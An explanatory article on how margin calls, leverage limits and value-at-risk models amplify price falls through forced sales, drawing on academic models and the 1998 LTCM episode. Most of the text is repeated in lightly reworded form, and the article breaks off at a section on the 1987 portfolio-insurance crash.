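# Feedback loops when automated risk models react to each other's outputs

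## How margin and risk limits turn a price fall into forced sales

Banks, brokers and clearing houses use computer models to decide how much a customer may borrow against an asset and how large a position a trader may hold. Recent prices are the main input to these models. When prices fall and become more volatile, the amount customers may borrow shrinks, and some holders have to sell. Their sales push prices lower, and the lower prices feed into every other firm's models. Risk models at separate firms can therefore react to one another without being connected, because they all use the same market prices. Economists have studied this feedback since the late 1980s.

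The feedback loop centres on forced sales, which are sales that a margin call, a limit or a rule requires, whatever the seller thinks the asset is worth. Most of them begin with borrowed money.

### Leverage, margin and who sets them

Leverage is an investor's total assets divided by its own capital. A fund that owns shares worth 100, bought with 10 of its own money and 90 of borrowed money, has leverage of 10, so a 1% move in the share price changes its capital by 10%.

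The lender holds the shares as collateral, which it may sell if the fund does not repay. It lends less than the shares are worth, and the difference, as a percentage of their value, is the haircut, here 10%. Hedge funds borrow this way from prime brokers (the bank desks that finance and service them) and in the repo market, where dealers and investors make short loans against securities. According to Brunnermeier and Pedersen's *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, all such lending follows the principle that the lender should be almost immune to the fund's losses. The haircut therefore has to cover the largest price drop the lender thinks plausible in the time it would need to notice a default and sell the collateral, often assumed to be five to ten days.

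Derivatives create leverage without a loan. A fund can buy a futures contract, an agreement to trade at a set price on a later date, on 100 worth of shares while putting up much less than 100. It posts collateral with a clearing house, a firm that stands between buyer and seller and collects margin from both. *Transparency and responsiveness of initial margin in centrally cleared markets* (BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO, 2025), a report by the standard-setters for banks, payment systems and securities markets, describes the two forms of margin. Variation margin is cash that the losing side pays, at least daily, to settle losses that have already occurred. Initial margin is collateral posted in advance to cover possible further losses while the clearing house closes out the position after a default. It rises when the clearing house's risk model measures more volatility. Clearing houses collect margin from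 their members, who collect it from their own clients and sometimes ask for more than the clearing house does.

Managers inside a bank or fund set their own limits, usually on value-at-risk. This is a model's estimate of the loss that will be exceeded only with a small set probability, such as on one day in a hundred. Since 1996, international rules have also let banks use their own value-at-risk models to calculate how much capital they need against market losses.

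These systems have different owners and purposes, but each in effect caps leverage at a level that depends on measured risk, as Aymanns and Farmer (2014) point out in *The dynamics of the leverage cycle*. If a position worth 100 needs 10 of capital, leverage cannot exceed 10. If the requirement rises to 12, the cap drops to 8.3.

People retain a good deal of discretion over the margin that computers calculate. A clearing house's staff can override the model, for instance by raising initial margin before an election to avoid having to raise it during a panic. BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO proposed that clearing houses publish the circumstances in which they may override the model and report the size and duration of overrides to their supervisors. On 6 May CPMI-IOSCO (2026), two of the three bodies behind that report, opened a consultation on adding its proposals to their guidance for clearing houses. The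 draft amendments cover both overrides and the tools that let customers simulate their margin. Prime brokers negotiate haircuts privately and sometimes fix them by contract for a period.

The customer has less discretion. It can choose which assets to sell, or find cash instead, but it cannot decline the margin call. Often it cannot predict the call either. Only 46% of the intermediaries that BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO surveyed had the data and tools to estimate a clearing house's margin call before it arrived. ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, raised the same problem in its response to the consultation.

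### The arithmetic of one forced sale

Suppose the fund's shares fall by 1%, leaving its assets worth 99. The debt is still 90, so its capital has dropped to 9 and its leverage has risen to 11. With a cap of 10, capital of 9 supports only 90 of assets, so the fund must sell 9.

A loss of 1 leads to a sale of 9 because each unit of capital was supporting ten units of assets. In general, a fund at its leverage limit L must sell (L − 1)% of its original assets for each 1% fall in price.

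The result is the same with futures. The fund has deposited 10 of initial margin against a position of 100. When the position falls to 99, the fund owes 1 in variation margin. If it pays from its deposit, it has 9 left, but a 10% requirement on 99 is 9.9. It must then add 0.9 in cash or cut the position by 9. *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2009) gives the rule for any leverage limit L: a borrower at the limit needs (L − 1)/L of new cash for every 1 that the collateral loses. Here, 0.9 of outside cash avoids a sale ten times as large, so even a modest reserve matters a lot to a leveraged fund.

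If the price fall also raises measured volatility, and the margin rate rises from 10% to 12% as a result, the fund's capital of 9 supports only 75 of assets (9 divided by 0.12). The fund must then sell 24, of which 9 is due to the loss and 15 to the higher margin rate. To keep its whole position, it would need 2.88 of new cash, almost a third of its remaining capital.

### From the sale to the next price fall

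The fund's sales affect others only because they move the price. Price impact is how much a sale of a given size moves the price.

Buyers seldom know that a sale is forced, so it can lower the price even though it carries no news about the asset. Bouchaud (2010), in *The endogenous dynamics of markets*, argues that on anonymous electronic markets nobody can tell an informed sale from an uninformed one, so prices respond to both. He also reports that large price moves are only weakly related to news. He and his colleagues defined a jump as a one-minute price move more than eight times the recent average, and found that a typical stock had one jump every day and a half but one news item every three days. Most jumps remained unexplained even when they counted market-wide and sector-wide moves as news.

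Estimates of price impact vary widely with what is being sold. For the American stock market as a whole, Gabaix and Koijen found in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* that investing $1 raises the market's total value by about $5. For a single company's shares, Bouchaud (2021) derives a multiplier of around one in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*. Assume that funds like the one in the example hold 1% of the stock market, so the market is worth 10,000 for every 100 they hold. A sale of 9 is 0.09% of the market, and with a multiplier of 5 it lowers prices by 0.45%. With a multiplier of one, the funds would have to own 5% of a company to have the same effect on its share price.

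That 0.45% fall is a new loss for the same funds. They must sell again, which lowers the price by about 0.45 × 0.45, or 0.2%, and so on. The loop gain is the further price fall caused by the forced sales that a fall of one unit triggers, and here it is 0.45. Writing g for the gain, an initial fall of 1% grows to

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

which for g = 0.45 comes to about 1.8%. (Following the fund round by round gives nearer 1.75%, because it has fewer assets left to lose on after each sale.) As long as g is below one, each round is smaller than the last and the spiral dies out. At one or above it does not, and prices keep falling until something outside the loop changes: new buyers arrive, somebody relaxes the rule, or the funds have nothing left to sell.

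### What makes the gain larger or smaller

The example also gives a formula for the gain. If funds at leverage limit L hold a share s of the market, and selling 1% of the market lowers prices by M per cent, then

g = (L − 1) × s × M

With L = 10, s = 0.01 and M = 5, this is 0.45 again. The total fall does not grow in proportion to leverage:

| Leverage limit | Forced sale per 100 of assets after a 1% fall | Loop gain | Total fall |
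|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.20 | 1.25% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.45 | 1.8% |
| 15 | 14 | 0.70 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 19 | 0.95 | 20% |

The last line is more a sign of instability than a forecast, since a fund with leverage of 20 loses all its capital after a 5% fall. But it shows that a market can look almost harmless shortly before it becomes dangerous.

The share s is larger when funds hold the same assets. If ten funds own the same asset, each one's sale causes losses for the other nine, whereas funds with different portfolios each push down the prices of their own holdings. At leverage of 10 and a multiplier of 5, the gain reaches one when funds with common holdings own just over 2% of the market. The multiplier M is higher in thin markets, and it can also rise during a crisis because the dealers who normally buy from sellers run short of capital too.

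Common thresholds matter because only funds at their limit have to sell. A fund that may use leverage of 10 but holds 100 of assets on 12.5 of capital has a leverage of 8. The 1% fall raises its leverage to 8.6, so it doesn't have to sell. It reaches its limit only after a fall of 2.8%. This buffer protects the market from small shocks, but less so from larger ones. An initial fall of 1.6% grows to about 2.9% through the sales of funds already at their limits. The cautious fund then has to sell too, which raises the gain partway through the spiral. Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that keeping such a buffer is the best policy for a trader who might face a margin call later, so we should expect some spread in the thresholds, though it narrows when all funds have had the same losses.

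Faster selling amplifies the price fall because fewer buyers can respond in time. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, the price returns to the asset's underlying value once more buyers reach the market, but the damage happens before they arrive. If models recalculate and funds sell within minutes, only investors who are already watching and have cash available can buy, and a fund that needs a week to raise new capital cannot raise it in time.

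Buyers who have not borrowed counteract forced sales. A price fall costs them money but triggers no margin call, and it makes the asset cheaper to buy. If they bought 4 of the 9 that the leveraged fund has to sell, the net sale would be 5, the gain would be 0.25, and the total fall would be 1.3%.

### Two spirals, one through losses and one through margins

The example so far has mostly held the margin rate fixed. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, lenders reset it, and the model distinguishes two loops. In the loss spiral, falling prices reduce traders' capital, so the traders sell and prices fall again. In the margin spiral, the price swing raises the lender's estimate of volatility, so the lender raises margins and traders must sell even if they have lost nothing.

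Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model has three groups. Customers want to trade but arrive at different times. Speculators buy from early sellers and hold until later buyers arrive. Financiers lend to the speculators and set margins to cover value-at-risk. How margins respond to a price fall depends on what the financiers know. If they know the asset's true value, they can lower the margin when the price falls below it, because the speculator's position will probably recover, and the lower margin steadies the market. If they see only prices, they cannot tell a wave of selling from bad news, so they treat the swing as risk and raise the margin. Brunnermeier and Pedersen point out that their equation for this second case, in which the margin rises with the size of the last price move, closely resembles how lenders and exchanges set margins in practice.

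Their main formula has the same form as the loop gain. When speculators lose one dollar of capital, the price changes by 1/(k − l). The term k is larger when margins are high and when customers buy readily as the price falls. The term l is the sum of the two spirals. One is how much the margin rises as the price drops, multiplied by the speculators' position, and the other is the losses on what they already held. The formula expands to 1/k + l/k² + l²/k³ + …, with one term for each trip round the loop, and l/k is the gain.

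Together, the two spirals therefore lower prices by more than the sum of their separate effects. If the loss spiral has a gain of 0.45 and the margin spiral a gain of 0.3, the first alone adds 0.8 percentage points to a 1% fall and the second alone adds 0.4. Acting together, they have a gain of 0.75 and add 3 percentage points. If every 1% fall brought a margin increase like the one from 10% to 12%, the forced sale of 24 would lower prices by a further 1.2%, which is a gain above one.

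The model can also produce a sudden price drop. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's numerical example, the asset is worth 120 and speculators have capital of 900. Two prices are stable, 120 and about 94. At 120, margins are low enough for speculators to buy everything that customers want to sell. At about 94, margins are higher and speculators can hold fewer shares, but customers also offer fewer, so the market still clears. If speculators lose 150, the higher price is no longer stable and the price falls to the only stable level left, even though the asset is still worth 120.

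Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund, nearly collapsed in 1998 even though it had prepared for margins to rise. It had estimated that in a crisis haircuts on top-rated commercial mortgages would go from 2% to 10%, and had negotiated loans on which many margins were fixed for several weeks. Other firms with similar trades had no such protection. Their margins rose, and as the spiral escalated, Long-Term Capital Management could no longer fund its own positions. Fourteen banks took it over that September.

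### Crashes without large shocks

Thurner and colleagues tested whether leverage alone can produce crashes. Their simulated market contains traders who buy and sell almost at random, and funds that buy whenever the asset is cheap. Unlike many earlier models of crashes, it has no traders who chase trends. When the funds could not borrow, the distribution of price changes was close to a bell curve, and the funds made the market slightly calmer. When they could borrow up to a leverage of 10, the distribution of price falls developed fat tails, meaning that extreme falls were far more common than under a bell curve. All the largest falls happened while at least one fund was at its leverage limit, and the random traders had usually been trading normally just before.

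This happens because a fund that was buying as the price dropped has to sell into further drops once it reaches its leverage limit, even though the asset is now a better bargain. Thurner and colleagues calculate that funds at the limit multiply volatility by about 1/(1 − λV/N), which is the loop-gain formula in different symbols. Here λ is the leverage limit, V is the asset's underlying value and N is the number of shares.

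They also found an effect of competition between funds, which the single-fund example cannot show. Funds with more leverage earned more in quiet times, so investors moved money to them, and the market's average leverage rose gradually until a crash wiped out the most leveraged funds. This did not require any manager to be reckless, because careful managers who kept their leverage low lost clients.

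These results come from a model with one asset and depend on the funds selling their shares. Thurner and colleagues point out that the feedback would disappear if a failed fund handed its shares to the bank and the bank kept them. They note that the lender to the failed Bear Stearns hedge funds kept the assets after trying to sell them and finding hardly any buyers.

### Risk that the models help to create

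A value-at-risk model treats volatility as unaffected by how firms act on its forecasts. That is reasonable for one small firm. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, argue that it fails when many firms act on similar forecasts, because their trades then affect volatility. They use the term endogenous risk for the volatility that the financial system adds to whatever the news would have caused. They compare this to the Millennium Bridge in London. A gust moves the bridge slightly, and the pedestrians all adjust their footing in the same way, which makes it sway more. If they stepped independently, their movements would cancel out.

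They make the argument precise with a model of banks that are indifferent to risk but must keep value-at-risk within their capital. A bank's maximum leverage is therefore one divided by its value-at-risk as a share of assets. Value-at-risk depends on volatility, which in turn depends on how much the banks can buy. In the model's solution, the volatility that banks expect and act on equals the volatility that results.

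Volatility depends on how much capital the banks have. When capital is plentiful, the banks absorb shocks and volatility is lower than the news alone would produce. As capital runs down, their risk limits bind and they sell as prices fall, which pushes volatility well above that level. Unrelated assets start to fall together because the same banks are selling them. The tighter limits make the banks look more risk-averse to outsiders, even though their appetite for risk hasn't changed.

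Danielsson and colleagues conclude that a model fed with prices from a calm period will produce low estimates of risk, partly because well-funded banks are suppressing that risk. The low estimates will allow the borrowing that makes the next fall worse. During the crisis, the model will overestimate risk and lead to too much selling. Rules like this, which tighten when markets fall and loosen when they rise, are called procyclical.

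There is evidence that banks behave roughly like this. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2012), in *Procyclical Leverage and Endogenous Risk*, plot two-year changes in the balance sheet of the British bank Barclays between 1992 and 2010. Its assets grew and shrank by hundreds of billions of pounds, and its debt moved almost pound for pound with them, but its risk-weighted assets, the total after adjusting for measured risk, hardly moved. The bank grew when its measured risk per pound of assets was low. Adrian and Shin, in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, also find that intermediaries have less leverage when their value-at-risk is high. Both findings fit the theory, but they establish only the first half of the loop, from measured risk to borrowing. Researchers still have to check case by case whether the resulting sales move prices enough to matter.

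### Prudent for one firm, harmful for all

Each decision is hard to fault on its own. Volatility tends to persist, so a lender who sees it rise is right to expect more of it and ask for more collateral. The fund's sale of 9 is small next to the market, so its manager can treat the price as given. But all the other managers reason the same way on the same day. Danielsson and colleagues call it a fallacy of composition to believe that a system must be safe because each firm in it is safe.

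Thurner and colleagues compared lenders who keep a fixed leverage limit with lenders who lower it whenever recent volatility has been high. The second policy is never looser than the first, yet it led to more defaults when the maximum leverage was between about 7 and 15, because every lender cut its limit at the same time and the funds had to sell to one another.

Danielsson and colleagues raise a similar worry about clearing houses. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, governments pushed privately negotiated derivatives into central clearing to stop one firm's default from bringing down its trading partners. Clearing makes such chains of default less likely, but it can also strengthen the spiral, because it brings frequent, standardised margin calls to trades that may have had none.

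Defenders of margin argue, with good reason, that a forced sale often prevents a worse one. Suppose nobody had made the fund in the example sell. After a 10% fall its capital would be gone, and the lender would bear any further loss. The lender would then want to sell the entire remaining position, 90 rather than 9. If the lender were also highly leveraged, the trouble would spread through unpaid debts as well as through prices. Margin prevents this by forcing a smaller sale earlier. Margin requirements rose steeply in March 2020, and BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO record that there were no widespread concerns that firms would fail to pay one another, although we can't tell from one episode what would have happened with lower margins. Danielsson and colleagues, whose own model shows value-at-risk limits amplifying a crisis, cite earlier theoretical work by Danielsson and Zigrand in which such a limit makes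 a systemic event less likely.

I think the two sides are less far apart than they sound, because they are mostly talking about different things.

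## How margin and risk limits turn a price fall into forced sales

Banks, brokers and clearing houses use computer models to decide how much a customer may borrow against an asset and how large a position a trader may hold. Recent prices are the main input to these models. When prices fall and become more volatile, customers may borrow less, and some holders have to sell. Their sales push prices lower, and the lower prices enter every other firm's model. Risk models at separate firms can therefore react to one another without being directly connected, because they all use the same market prices. Economists have studied this feedback since the late 1980s.

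The feedback loop centres on forced sales, which a margin call, a limit or a rule requires, whatever the seller thinks the asset is worth. Most of them begin with borrowed money.

### Leverage, margin and who sets them

Leverage is an investor's total assets divided by their own capital. If a fund buys shares worth 100 with 10 of its own money and 90 of borrowed money, its leverage is 10, so a 1% move in the share price changes its capital by 10%.

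The lender holds the shares as collateral and may sell them if the fund does not repay. To protect itself, it lends less than the shares are worth. The percentage it takes off their value is the haircut, here 10%. Hedge funds borrow this way from prime brokers (the bank desks that finance and service them) and in the repo market, where dealers and investors make short loans against securities. Brunnermeier and Pedersen, in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, say the principle behind such lending is that the lender should be almost immune to the fund's losses. The haircut has to cover the largest price drop the lender thinks plausible in the time it would need to notice a default and sell the collateral. Lenders often assume this would take five to ten days.

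Derivatives create leverage without a loan. A fund can gain exposure to 100 worth of shares for far less than 100 upfront by buying a futures contract, an agreement to trade at a set price on a later date. It must post collateral with a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and collects margin from both. *Transparency and responsiveness of initial margin in centrally cleared markets* (BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO, 2025), from the global standard-setters for banks, payment systems and securities markets, describes the two forms of margin. Variation margin is cash that the losing side pays, usually daily or more often, to settle losses already incurred. Initial margin is collateral that both sides post in advance to cover what a position might still lose while the clearing house closes it out after a default. Initial margin rises when the clearing house's risk model measures more volatility.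 Clearing houses collect margin from their members, who collect it from their own clients and sometimes ask for more than the clearing house does.

Managers at banks and funds also set their own limits, usually on value-at-risk. This is a model's estimate of the loss that actual losses will exceed with only a set small probability, such as one day in a hundred. Since 1996, international rules have also let banks use their own value-at-risk models to calculate how much capital they need against market losses.

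These systems have different owners and purposes, but *The dynamics of the leverage cycle* (Aymanns and Farmer, 2014) points out that each effectively caps leverage at a level that depends on measured risk. If a position worth 100 requires 10 of capital, leverage cannot exceed 10. If the requirement rises to 12, the cap falls to 8.3.

Computers calculate margin, but people keep a good deal of discretion over it. A clearing house's staff can override the model, for instance by raising initial margin before an election so that the increase does not come in the middle of a panic. The BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO report proposed that clearing houses publish when they may do this and tell their supervisors how large overrides are and how long they last. On 6 May CPMI-IOSCO (2026), two of the three bodies behind that report, opened a consultation on adding its proposals to their guidance for clearing houses.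 The draft amendments cover overrides and the tools that let customers simulate their margin. Prime brokers negotiate haircuts privately and sometimes fix them by contract for a period.

The customer has less discretion. It can choose which assets to sell, or find cash instead, but it cannot decline the call. Often it cannot predict the call either. Only 46% of the intermediaries that BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO surveyed had the data and tools to estimate a clearing house's margin call before it arrived. ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, made a similar complaint in its response to the consultation.

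### The arithmetic of one forced sale

Suppose the shares the fund holds fall by 1%, reducing its assets from 100 to 99. Its debt is still 90, so its capital drops to 9 and its leverage rises to 11. With a leverage cap of 10, capital of 9 supports assets of only 90, so the fund must sell shares worth 9.

The sale is nine times the loss because each unit of capital supported ten units of assets. In general, a fund at its leverage limit L must sell (L − 1)% of its original assets for each 1% fall in price.

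The result is the same with futures. Suppose the fund has deposited 10 of initial margin against a position of 100. When the position falls to 99, the fund pays 1 in variation margin. If that comes out of its deposit, it has 9 left, but a 10% margin requirement is now 9.9. The fund can either add 0.9 in cash or cut the position by 9. Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos (2009), in *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility*, give the general rule that a borrower at a leverage limit of L needs (L − 1)/L of new cash for every 1 that the collateral loses. Here L is 10, so 0.9 of outside cash avoids a sale of 9, which is why even a modest reserve matters so much to a leveraged fund.

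If the price fall also raises measured volatility, and this pushes the margin rate from 10% to 12%, the fund's capital of 9 supports only 75 of assets (9 divided by 0.12), so it must sell 24. The loss accounts for 9 of these and the higher margin rate for the other 15. To keep its whole position, the fund would need 2.88 of new cash, almost a third of its remaining capital.

### From the sale to the next price fall

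The fund's sales affect others only because they move the price. Price impact is how far a sale of a given size moves the price.

A forced sale can lower the price even though it carries no news about the asset, because buyers seldom know that it is forced. In *The endogenous dynamics of markets*, Bouchaud (2010) argues that nobody on anonymous electronic markets can tell an informed sale from an uninformed one, so prices respond to both. He also reports that large price moves are only weakly related to news. He and his colleagues defined a jump as a one-minute price move more than eight times the recent average. They found that a typical stock had one jump every day and a half, but only one news item every three days. Counting market-wide and sector-wide moves as news still left most jumps unexplained.

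Estimates of price impact are larger for the whole stock market than for a single company's shares. Gabaix and Koijen found in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* that investing $1 in the stock market raises its total value by about $5. For one company's shares, Bouchaud (2021), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, derives a multiplier of around one. If funds like the one in the example hold 1% of the stock market, the market is worth 10,000 for every 100 they hold. A sale of 9 is then 0.09% of the market, and with a multiplier of 5 it lowers prices by 0.45%. With a multiplier of one, the funds would have to own 5% of a company to lower its share price by the same percentage.

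That 0.45% fall is a new loss for the same funds. They must sell again, which lowers the price by about 0.45 × 0.45, or 0.2%, and so on. The loop gain is the further price fall that results from the forced sales triggered by a fall of one unit, and here it is 0.45. Writing g for the gain, an initial fall of 1% grows to

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

which for g = 0.45 comes to about 1.8%. (Following the fund round by round gives nearer 1.75%, because it has fewer assets left to lose on after each sale.) As long as g is below one, each round is smaller than the last and the spiral dies out. At one or above it does not, and prices keep falling until something outside the loop changes: new buyers arrive, somebody relaxes the rule, or the funds have nothing left to sell.

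### What makes the gain larger or smaller

The example also gives a formula for the gain. If funds at leverage limit L hold a share s of the market, and selling 1% of the market lowers prices by M per cent, then

g = (L − 1) × s × M

With L = 10, s = 0.01 and M = 5, this is 0.45 again. The total fall does not grow in proportion to leverage:

| Leverage limit | Forced sale per 100 of assets after a 1% fall | Loop gain | Total fall |
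|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.20 | 1.25% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.45 | 1.8% |
| 15 | 14 | 0.70 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 19 | 0.95 | 20% |

The last line is more a sign of instability than a forecast, because a 5% fall eliminates all the capital of a fund with leverage of 20. Still, raising leverage from 15 to 20 has a much larger effect than raising it from 5 to 10.

The share s is larger when funds hold the same assets. If ten funds own the same asset, each one's sales cause losses for the other nine, whereas funds with different portfolios push down only the prices of their own assets. At leverage of 10 and a multiplier of 5, the gain reaches one when such funds hold just over 2% of the market. The multiplier M is higher in thin markets, and it can rise during a crisis because the dealers who normally buy from sellers also run short of capital.

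Common thresholds matter because only funds at their limit have to sell. A fund that may use leverage of 10 but holds 100 of assets on 12.5 of capital, a leverage of 8, does not have to sell after the 1% fall, which raises its leverage to 8.6. It reaches its limit only after a fall of 2.8%. This buffer protects the market from small shocks but is less effective against larger ones. Sales by funds already at their limits turn an initial fall of 1.6% into one of about 2.9%, at which point the cautious fund must sell too, and the feedback gain rises partway through the spiral. Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that keeping such a buffer is the best policy for a trader who might face a margin call later, so thresholds should differ somewhat between funds. They differ less when all the funds have had the same losses.

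Faster selling strengthens the feedback loop because it leaves out potential buyers. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, the price returns to the asset's underlying value once these buyers reach the market, but the damage happens before then. If models recalculate and funds sell within minutes, only investors who are already watching the market and have cash available can buy, and a fund that could have raised new capital in a week has no time to do so.

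Buyers who have not borrowed offset some of the forced selling. A fall costs them money but triggers no margin call, and the lower price gives them a reason to buy. If they bought 4 of the 9 that the leveraged fund has to sell, the net sale would be 5, the gain would be 0.25, and the total fall would be 1.3%.

### Two spirals, one through losses and one through margins

The loop-gain calculation held the margin rate fixed. Brunnermeier and Pedersen built a model in which lenders reset it, and they distinguish two loops. In the loss spiral, falling prices reduce traders' capital, so they sell and prices fall further. In the margin spiral, a price swing raises lenders' estimates of volatility, so lenders raise margins and traders must sell even if they have lost nothing.

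The model has three groups. Customers want to trade but arrive at different times. Speculators buy from early sellers and hold until later buyers arrive. Financiers lend to the speculators and set margins to cover value-at-risk. How they adjust those margins depends on what they know. If they know the asset's true value and the price falls below it, they expect that the speculator's position will probably recover, so they can lower the margin, which steadies the market. If they see only prices, they cannot tell a wave of selling from bad news, so they treat the price swing as risk and raise the margin. Brunnermeier and Pedersen note that their equation for uninformed lenders, in which the margin rises with the size of the last price move, corresponds closely to how lenders and exchanges set margins in practice.

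Their main formula, which has the same form as the loop gain, gives the effect on price of a one-dollar loss of speculators' capital as 1/(k − l). k is larger when margins are high and when customers buy readily as the price falls. l is the sum of the two spirals. The first is how much the margin rises as the price drops, multiplied by the speculators' position. The second is the size of the holding on which they were already losing money. The formula expands to 1/k + l/k² + l²/k³ + …, with one term for each trip round the loop, and l/k is the gain.

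The two spirals therefore do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the loss spiral has a gain of 0.45 and the margin spiral a gain of 0.3. Alone, the loss spiral would add 0.8 percentage points to a 1% fall, and the margin spiral would add 0.4. Together they have a gain of 0.75 and would add 3 points. If every 1% fall brought a margin increase like the one from 10% to 12%, the forced sale of 24 would lower prices by a further 1.2%, so the gain would exceed one.

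The model can also produce a sudden fall in price. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's numerical example, the asset is worth 120 and speculators have capital of 900. Two prices are stable, 120 and about 94. At 120, margins are low enough for speculators to buy everything that customers want to sell. At about 94, margins are higher and speculators can hold fewer shares, but customers also offer fewer, so the market still clears. If the speculators lose 150 in an unrelated business, 120 is no longer stable and the price falls to the lower level, even though the asset is still worth 120.

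The near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 shows that a firm can prepare for higher margins and still be hurt when others have not. The fund had estimated that haircuts on top-rated commercial mortgages would rise from 2% to 10% in a crisis, and it had negotiated fixed margins for several weeks on many of its loans. Other firms with similar trades had no such protection. Their margins rose, and as the spiral escalated, the fund could no longer finance its own positions. Fourteen banks took it over that September.

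### Crashes without large shocks

Thurner and colleagues tested how far leverage alone can produce crashes. Their simulated market contains traders who buy and sell almost at random, and funds that buy whenever the asset is cheap. Unlike many earlier models of crashes, it has no traders who chase trends. When the funds could not borrow, price changes roughly followed a bell curve, and the funds made the market slightly calmer. When they could borrow up to a leverage of 10, the distribution of price falls developed fat tails, meaning that extreme falls were far more common than a bell curve would predict. All the largest falls happened while at least one fund was at its leverage limit, and the random traders had usually done nothing unusual just before.

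A fund with little borrowing buys as the price drops, but once it reaches its leverage limit it has to sell, even though the asset is now a better bargain than before. Thurner and colleagues calculate that funds at the limit multiply volatility by about 1/(1 − λV/N), where λ is the leverage limit, V the asset's underlying value and N the number of shares. This has the same form as the loop-gain formula.

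They also found that funds with more leverage earned more in quiet times, so investors moved money to them. The market's average leverage rose gradually until a crash wiped out the most leveraged funds. No manager had to be reckless for this to happen, because careful managers who kept leverage low attracted less money.

All of this comes from a model with one asset, and the result depends on the funds selling. Thurner and colleagues note that the feedback would vanish if a failed fund handed its shares to the bank and the bank kept them. They say this happened with the failed Bear Stearns hedge funds, whose bank tried to sell the assets, found hardly any buyers and kept them.

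### Risk that the models help to create

Most value-at-risk models assume that volatility doesn't depend on how firms respond to forecasts of it. That is reasonable for one small firm. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, argue that the assumption fails when many firms act on similar forecasts, because their trades then affect volatility. They use the term endogenous risk for the volatility that the financial system adds to what the news alone would have caused. They compare this to the Millennium Bridge in London. When a gust moves the bridge slightly, the pedestrians all adjust their footing in the same way and make it sway more, whereas independent steps would have had little effect.

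They make the argument precise with a model of banks that are indifferent to risk but must keep their value-at-risk within their capital. Each bank's leverage is one divided by its value-at-risk as a share of assets. Value-at-risk depends on volatility, which depends in turn on how much the banks can buy. In the model's solution, the volatility that banks expect and act on equals the volatility that results.

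That level moves with the banks' capital. When capital is plentiful, the banks absorb shocks, and volatility is lower than the news alone would produce. As capital runs down, the limits bind harder, the banks sell into falls, and volatility rises well above that level. Unrelated assets start to fall together because the same banks are selling them. To an outsider, the banks appear to have become more cautious, although only the tightness of their limits has changed.

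Danielsson and colleagues conclude that a model using prices from a calm period will produce a low estimate of risk, partly because well-funded banks are suppressing risk at the time. The low estimate permits borrowing that makes the next price fall worse. During the crisis, the same model will overestimate risk and so require too much selling. Rules like this, which tighten when markets fall and loosen when they rise, are called procyclical.

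There is evidence that banks behave roughly like this. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2012), in *Procyclical Leverage and Endogenous Risk*, plot two-year changes in the balance sheet of the British bank Barclays between 1992 and 2010. Its assets grew and shrank by hundreds of billions of pounds, and its debt changed by almost the same amount. Its risk-weighted assets, the total after adjusting for measured risk, hardly changed, because the bank grew when its measured risk per pound of assets was low. Adrian and Shin, in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, likewise find that intermediaries have less leverage when their value-at-risk is high. Both findings fit the theory, but they concern only the link between measured risk and borrowing. They don't show whether the resulting sales move prices enough to matter, which differs from one episode to the next.

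### Prudent for one firm, harmful for all

Each decision is hard to fault on its own. Volatility tends to persist, so a lender who sees it rise is right to expect more and ask for more collateral. The fund's sale of 9 is small relative to the market, so its manager can treat the price as given. But all the other managers reason the same way on the same day. Danielsson and colleagues call it a fallacy of composition to believe that a system must be safe if each firm in it is safe.

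Thurner and colleagues compared lenders who keep a fixed leverage limit with lenders who lower it when recent volatility has been high. The volatility-based limit is never looser than the fixed one, but it led to more defaults when the maximum leverage was between about 7 and 15, because every lender cut its limit at the same time and the funds all had to sell at once.

Danielsson and colleagues raise a similar worry about clearing houses. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, governments pushed privately negotiated derivatives into central clearing so that the default of any one firm would do less damage to the system. But clearing also brings frequent, standardised margin calls to trades that may have had none, so it can strengthen the spiral of margin calls and forced sales while reducing the risk that one default leads to others.

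Defenders of margin argue, with good reason, that avoiding a forced sale often leads to a worse one. Suppose nobody had made the fund in the example sell. After a 10% fall its capital would be gone and any further loss would belong to the lender, who would then want to sell the entire remaining position of 90, rather than 9. If the lender were also highly leveraged, losses would spread through unpaid debts as well as through prices. Margin stops this process early. In March 2020 margin requirements rose steeply, and BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO report that there were no widespread concerns that firms would fail to pay one another, though we cannot tell from one episode what would have happened with lower margins. Theory also provides some support. In Danielsson and colleagues' own model, value-at-risk limits amplify a crisis, but they cite earlier work by Danielsson and Zigrand in which such a limit makes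 a systemic event less likely.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The reply is a defence of having margin, and Thurner and colleagues do not dispute that, since they say banks should keep leverage at a reasonable level. Their simulation is evidence against raising the requirement during the fall. If the fund in the example had faced a 12% requirement from the start, its capital of 10 would have supported 83 of assets, and the same 1% fall would have forced it to sell about 6 instead of 24. But it would also have held a smaller position through all the quiet years, and neither the fund nor a lender competing for its business has much reason to choose that.

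## Portfolio insurance in the crash of October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 22.6%, far more than any earlier one-day fall in American share prices. Some of the biggest sellers that day were managers acting for pension funds that had not borrowed to buy their shares. They sold because of portfolio insurance, a computerised trading rule that cut a fund's exposure to shares whenever prices fell.

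### Selling by formula

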